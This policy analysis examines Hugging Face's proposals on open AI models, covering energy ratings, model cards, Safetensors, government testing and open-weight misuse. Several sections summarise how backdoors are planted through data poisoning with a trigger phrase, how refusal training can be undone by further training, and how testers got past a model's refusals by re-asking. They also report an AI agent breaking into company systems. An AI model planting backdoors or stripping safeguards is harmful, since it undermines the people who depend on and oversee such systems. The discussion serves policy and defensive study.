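Hugging Face asked for federal standards for measuring and reporting efficiency, and cited "the Energy Star rating for models" as an example tool. It was probably referring to AI Energy Score, its own rating project. The project launched with 166 models and 10 common tasks, such as summarising text and generating images, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*.

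The testers run models on the same task and standardised hardware so that the results are comparable, as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains. They measure the electricity that the graphics processors use and rank the models, from five stars for the fifth that use the least energy to one star for the fifth that use the most. Hugging Face recalculates the stars whenever it updates the table, so a model can lose a star because its competitors have improved. Its measurement in watt-hours stays the same, which makes that figure more useful than the stars to someone writing a purchasing rule.

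The rating shows that the idea is workable, but it covers only the energy that processors use during inference. It leaves out training, cooling and the quality of the answers. An efficiency label on a refrigerator is useful because buyers can assume that the refrigerator keeps food cold, but they can't assume that a language model gives good answers. AI World (2025) found that reasoning models use much more energy per query than standard models, even when they are efficient per token, because they write longer answers. The extra energy may be justified if the longer answer is right and the shorter one is wrong.

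Engineers at the University of Michigan, who launched a separate energy leaderboard, found that a model's energy use can vary dramatically depending on how a company deploys it, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Energy Use* (2026). A rating based on one standard set-up can therefore rank models without predicting how much electricity they will use in practice.

The best argument for federal involvement is that Hugging Face can measure the energy use of closed models only if their developers volunteer. It can test open models without permission, and it offers closed developers a secure way to have theirs tested. The government could require an energy measurement before federal agencies buy a model.

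The Plan does not include an efficiency rating. The White House responded to scarce electricity by seeking to increase supply, through faster permits, federal land for data centres and a bigger grid. The Wilson Center's audit lists considerable activity, including a programme of about $1.9 billion to upgrade transmission lines, but no completed data centres or new power that it could attribute to the Plan by late August 2026. The White House could have added a rating while expanding supply, and it would have cost little by comparison. But a rating might have looked like the kind of requirement the administration had promised to remove.

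### The research strategy and the small-business meeting

The Plan's fourth action on open models was to publish a new national strategy for AI research and development. The government had already asked for comments on the strategy between 29 April and 29 May 2025 and received 333 relevant responses, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, a page run by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. Officials said they would also consider comments submitted for the Plan, which included Hugging Face's March submission.

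The company sent a new comment anyway, which was more specific than the first, judging by its summary in Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan*. Hugging Face recommended making NAIRR a permanent, publicly funded source of computing, with some of it reserved for high-risk and interdisciplinary research. It also wanted the government to pay to digitise public records and cultural archives, and to fund research into compression and into designs that may be more efficient than the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It justified public spending better than it had in March, arguing that private investors neglect work with large public benefits and small profits.

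It also made more modest claims about its main examples. It described OlympicCoder as beating Claude 3.5 instead of Claude 3.7, and OLMo 2 as rivalling "similarly sized GPT4o" instead of o1-mini. The OLMo 2 comparison was closer to correct, but the model should have been named as GPT-4o mini.

The strategy does not seem to have been published. The White House's list of science-office releases up to late October 2026 does not include it. Agencies have instead received annual guidance. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reports that a September 2025 memo put AI and quantum computing at the top of research priorities for fiscal year 2027. Such guidance sets out which fields agencies should favour in their budgets, but it doesn't settle the questions Hugging Face raised about which AI research the government should fund and who should be able to use the results.

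The fifth action was for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to hold a meeting to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. NTIA was a reasonable choice because it had run a public consultation on open-weight models under President Biden, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out. There seems to be no public record that the meeting had taken place by December 2026. This isn't unusual for the Plan, since the Wilson Center classed 33 of the 103 recommendations as impossible to verify from public sources. But a meeting is among the easiest things for a government to arrange, and this was the only action in the section specifically about open models.

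### The critical technology list

In August 2026 the White House updated its list of technologies critical to national security, cutting it from 18 areas to 14, according to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported that none of the 12 subfields under AI is open-weight AI. Stan also found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the rest of the 24-page strategy that contains the list.

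The omission of open models from the list of subfields in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) means less than the headline suggests. The subfields are kinds of technology, such as foundation models, robotics and multi-agent systems, whereas openness is a way of releasing a model. The list doesn't mention closed models either. An open-weight language model falls under foundation models, and the strategy describes the subfields as illustrations "not meant to be comprehensive".

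The absence of open models from the whole strategy is more significant. A year earlier, the Plan had said that open models have geostrategic value, and a strategy on technology and national security was an obvious place to follow that up. The strategy does ask agencies to let American companies, including small ones, use federal research facilities for work that serves national security. Apart from that restriction, this is close to what Hugging Face wanted. The strategy also promises a more detailed plan for each technology area, so the AI plan could still include open models.

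## Security through transparency

In the third part of its submission, Hugging Face argued that openness makes AI more secure. It said AI systems pose some new problems but "remain first and foremost digital information systems", so people protecting them should draw on decades of experience with ordinary software.

Much of this is right. A model runs on normal servers inside normal programs, and a thief with a stolen password doesn't need to understand neural networks. The comparison with open-source software works less well for the model itself. A flaw in software is usually in particular lines of code, which one person can rewrite and others can check. A model's weights are billions of numbers, so outsiders can test a published model as much as they like, but they mostly can't find its flaws by reading the weights. The White House concedes in the Plan that experts "often cannot explain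 why a model produced a specific output".

Hugging Face named four practices it thought would help security: documenting models, opening training data to inspection, running models on isolated machines and storing weights in secure file formats.

### A list of components

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in thousands of products. Organisations with a good bill of materials could look up whether they were using it, but many others struggled to find out.

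Hugging Face suggested that model cards and training information could serve the same purpose for AI. A model card is a document that developers publish with a model, typically describing its purpose, training, test results and known weaknesses. If someone found a hidden flaw in a popular model, a bank with good records could check which of its systems were built on that model. At present it might not be able to, because developers don't always disclose which models they built on, as with Cursor's Composer 2.

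Model cards are less dependable than lists of software components because people write the cards and can leave things out, while tools can generate much of a software list automatically. They are also harder to act on. A program either contains the faulty version of Log4j or it doesn't, but a model trained on a flawed model's answers may not have picked up the flaw. The bank could use the card to identify which systems to test, but not which ones are unsafe. Model cards also offer little protection against attacks on a sound model, such as a web page with hidden instructions for an AI agent.

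Hugging Face wanted everyone who uses AI where security is at stake to have enough information to identify risks. It didn't specify what developers should disclose, or to whom. A closed developer could meet the request by showing its records to customers in confidence, so the argument supports documentation more than openness.

### What training data can reveal

Hugging Face recommended fully open models for the most critical uses because investigators can examine the training data before certifying the models. This addresses threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them. The documents can give a model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase.

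*A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Attackers therefore may not need to control a fixed share of the training data, a requirement that would make large models much harder to poison. The experiment does not show whether the same holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

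Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, which was roughly 260 billion tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million was poisoned. An inspector who read 100,000 documents at random would have a 9 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Software can search the whole collection and would easily find 250 documents that share a strange phrase followed by nonsense. A more careful attacker would write documents that look ordinary, so inspection can find some poisoned documents but can't show that there are none.

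Access to the training data is more useful once something has gone wrong. If a fully open model misbehaves, anyone can look for the documents responsible and check which other models were trained on them. Users of models that are not fully open have to rely on the developer to do this.

Inspecting the data also can't detect tampering that happens after training. Someone could take a clean model, train it briefly on bad examples and upload it under a similar name. A certifier would have to confirm that the published data produced the model in question, and the most direct way to do that is to repeat the training, which is expensive.

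### Isolated machines and safer files

An organisation can run an open-weight model on an air-gapped machine, which has no connection to outside networks. This keeps confidential questions away from the model's developer and makes it much harder for a remote attacker to reach the system. It also prevents the developer from changing or withdrawing the model, which Hugging Face said made it more reliable.

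Isolation doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the weights, since the trigger could arrive in a document that an employee brings in. It also doesn't stop dishonest employees, and it slows updates because someone has to carry them to the isolated machines. Developers of closed models can also install them on a customer's isolated machines if both sides agree. With open weights, a small hospital can run a model this way without negotiating a contract.

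Secure file formats address a narrower threat, malicious code hidden in model files. Developers used to share many models in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions the computer carries out when it opens the file. Hugging Face developed an alternative called Safetensors, which stores a model's numbers and a description of their layout but no executable code.

This solves most of that problem with few drawbacks and is the clearest success of the software approach. But some models also need separate code files, which can be malicious, and storing a poisoned model in a safe file does not remove the poisoning.

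### Who should test AI

Hugging Face's other security proposals concerned evaluation. It complained that developers' private tests are hard to compare and get little scrutiny, and asked the government to work with companies on evaluations under "an explicit mandate to prioritize open evaluation data and tooling". It also wanted agencies to train staff to choose, run and interpret tests of the systems they buy. General scores may not predict how well a system does a particular job, and Hugging Face noted error rates as high as 19 per cent in some healthcare applications.

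Developers can train on the questions in open tests, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then become a poor measure of a model's ability. Hugging Face's submission doesn't discuss this drawback. A sensible compromise is to publish the methods and software while keeping some questions secret.

The White House adopted much of this agenda. Its plan, as archived by AGORA, directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidelines that help agencies run their own evaluations. It also calls for meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can share what they've learned, and for realistic testbeds in fields such as healthcare and agriculture. It omits the mandate for open test data. The closest provision proposes trial schemes in which companies could test AI tools quickly if they committed to sharing data and results.

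The Plan names data poisoning as a threat and says safety-critical AI should be secure by design. Under the Plan, the Department of Homeland Security would lead a new centre for sharing information about threats to AI, and the director of national intelligence would publish an assurance standard for intelligence agencies. But the Plan does not include a general documentation standard of the kind Hugging Face wanted.

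The plan for sharing threats is weaker without a basic record of the models and datasets used to build each system. A warning about a compromised model helps a water company only if the company knows whether its software uses that model. Developers would do most of the work of keeping this record, and they already know which models and datasets they started from.

### NIST's framework and CAISI

Hugging Face wanted NIST to do more to bring together experts from universities, companies and government. It praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, and said the framework's questions had directly shaped Hugging Face's own documentation and evaluation tools.

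The White House gave NIST a larger role but also told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. These edits needn't affect the parts on security, but they could affect others that Hugging Face valued, such as the guidance on resource use, which the company had cited in arguing for efficient models. Developers may also feel less pressure to report how well a model works for different groups, which was one of the original purposes of model cards.

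NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for much of the testing. It was called the AI Safety Institute when Hugging Face wrote its submission. Under the Plan, CAISI works with American developers to test frontier models (the most capable ones) for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also examines Chinese models for censorship, propaganda and backdoors.

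CAISI needs a company's cooperation to test a closed model before release. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 (RTTNews, *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*) and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). It can download a Chinese open-weight model on the day it comes out and test it without asking anyone, which is a security benefit of openness. But CAISI usually has to look for backdoors without seeing the training data, and this is Hugging Face's best argument for fully open models.

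### Misuse of released weights

All four of Hugging Face's practices protect the people who use a model, but none protects other people from malicious users. The submission doesn't discuss this risk, which is the most serious gap in the company's case.

The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. None of these measures work on someone who has downloaded a model's weights. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing its weights, but users can often undo this with a little more training.

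AISI, whose open testing tools Hugging Face had praised in its submission, measured how quickly this risk is approaching. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

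DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its safeguards barely slowed the testers, who got past refusals by asking again a few times. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. AISI also considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It warned that the short gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did little to get the best performance out of them.

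### The reply from open-model companies

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement by 25 companies and organisations, including Hugging Face. The list of signatories soon grew to 32, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the administration might restrict open models.

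The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. Hugging Face had left this problem out sixteen months earlier. The signatories still opposed a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses first. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

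Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems that month. The company said it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the attack after the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests.

This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but it doesn't show whether releasing a given model helps defenders more than attackers. A company can scan its own code before anyone else sees it, which favours defence, but many hospitals and local utilities take months to install a fix they know about. Developers of closed models could also give approved defenders less restricted versions, but that would help large security firms more than small organisations, which might not get approval in time.

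Anthropic has been the most prominent critic of releasing frontier models openly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that such models become harder to control as they improve because developers can't revoke or update them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia replied that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". This is true of misuse in general, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point about control, which the joint statement concedes. Both companies have a commercial interest in the debate, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run models of any kind.

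Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the United States develop open models that are safer from the start, with dangerous abilities removed and safeguards that are hard to strip out. The government would promise to pay developers whose models met set standards for performance and safety, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. This would answer the objection better than another appeal to openness, if the technical methods work. They may be harder to apply to hacking than to biological weapons, because a model good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

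### Testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out using the framework to create a licensing requirement, and it doesn't mention open weights.

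Officials showed companies the framework on 4 August. It covers only closed models, and under its terms nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett about the exemption (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting were already considering whether to include open models. A week later, the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), which cites WIRED.

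In one respect, the case for exempting open models is weaker than the case for exempting closed ones. If testers find a problem with a closed model after its release, the developer can restrict or withdraw it, whereas the only chance to prevent the harm from an open model is before release.

The best defence of the exemption is that open models trail closed ones, so the government will usually have seen similar abilities in a closed model several months earlier. That gives it time to warn defenders, but it doesn't put safeguards on the open model. The defence also depends on the gap between open and closed models, which AISI found was shrinking. Including open models only when they reach the frontier would leave out a model that is four months behind but still better at hacking than anything previously available without safeguards.

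Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that the framework relies on voluntary cooperation and was never designed for laboratories in rival countries. If only American open models faced stricter testing, users could still download Chinese ones, which already dominate the market. The testing would still have some value if an American laboratory were about to release a model more capable than any Chinese open model.

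The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. As a result, mainly large companies knew the rules.

There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since attackers could use the questions and developers could train their models on them. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for deciding which models the government tests. A small laboratory needs to know those rules before it plans a release.
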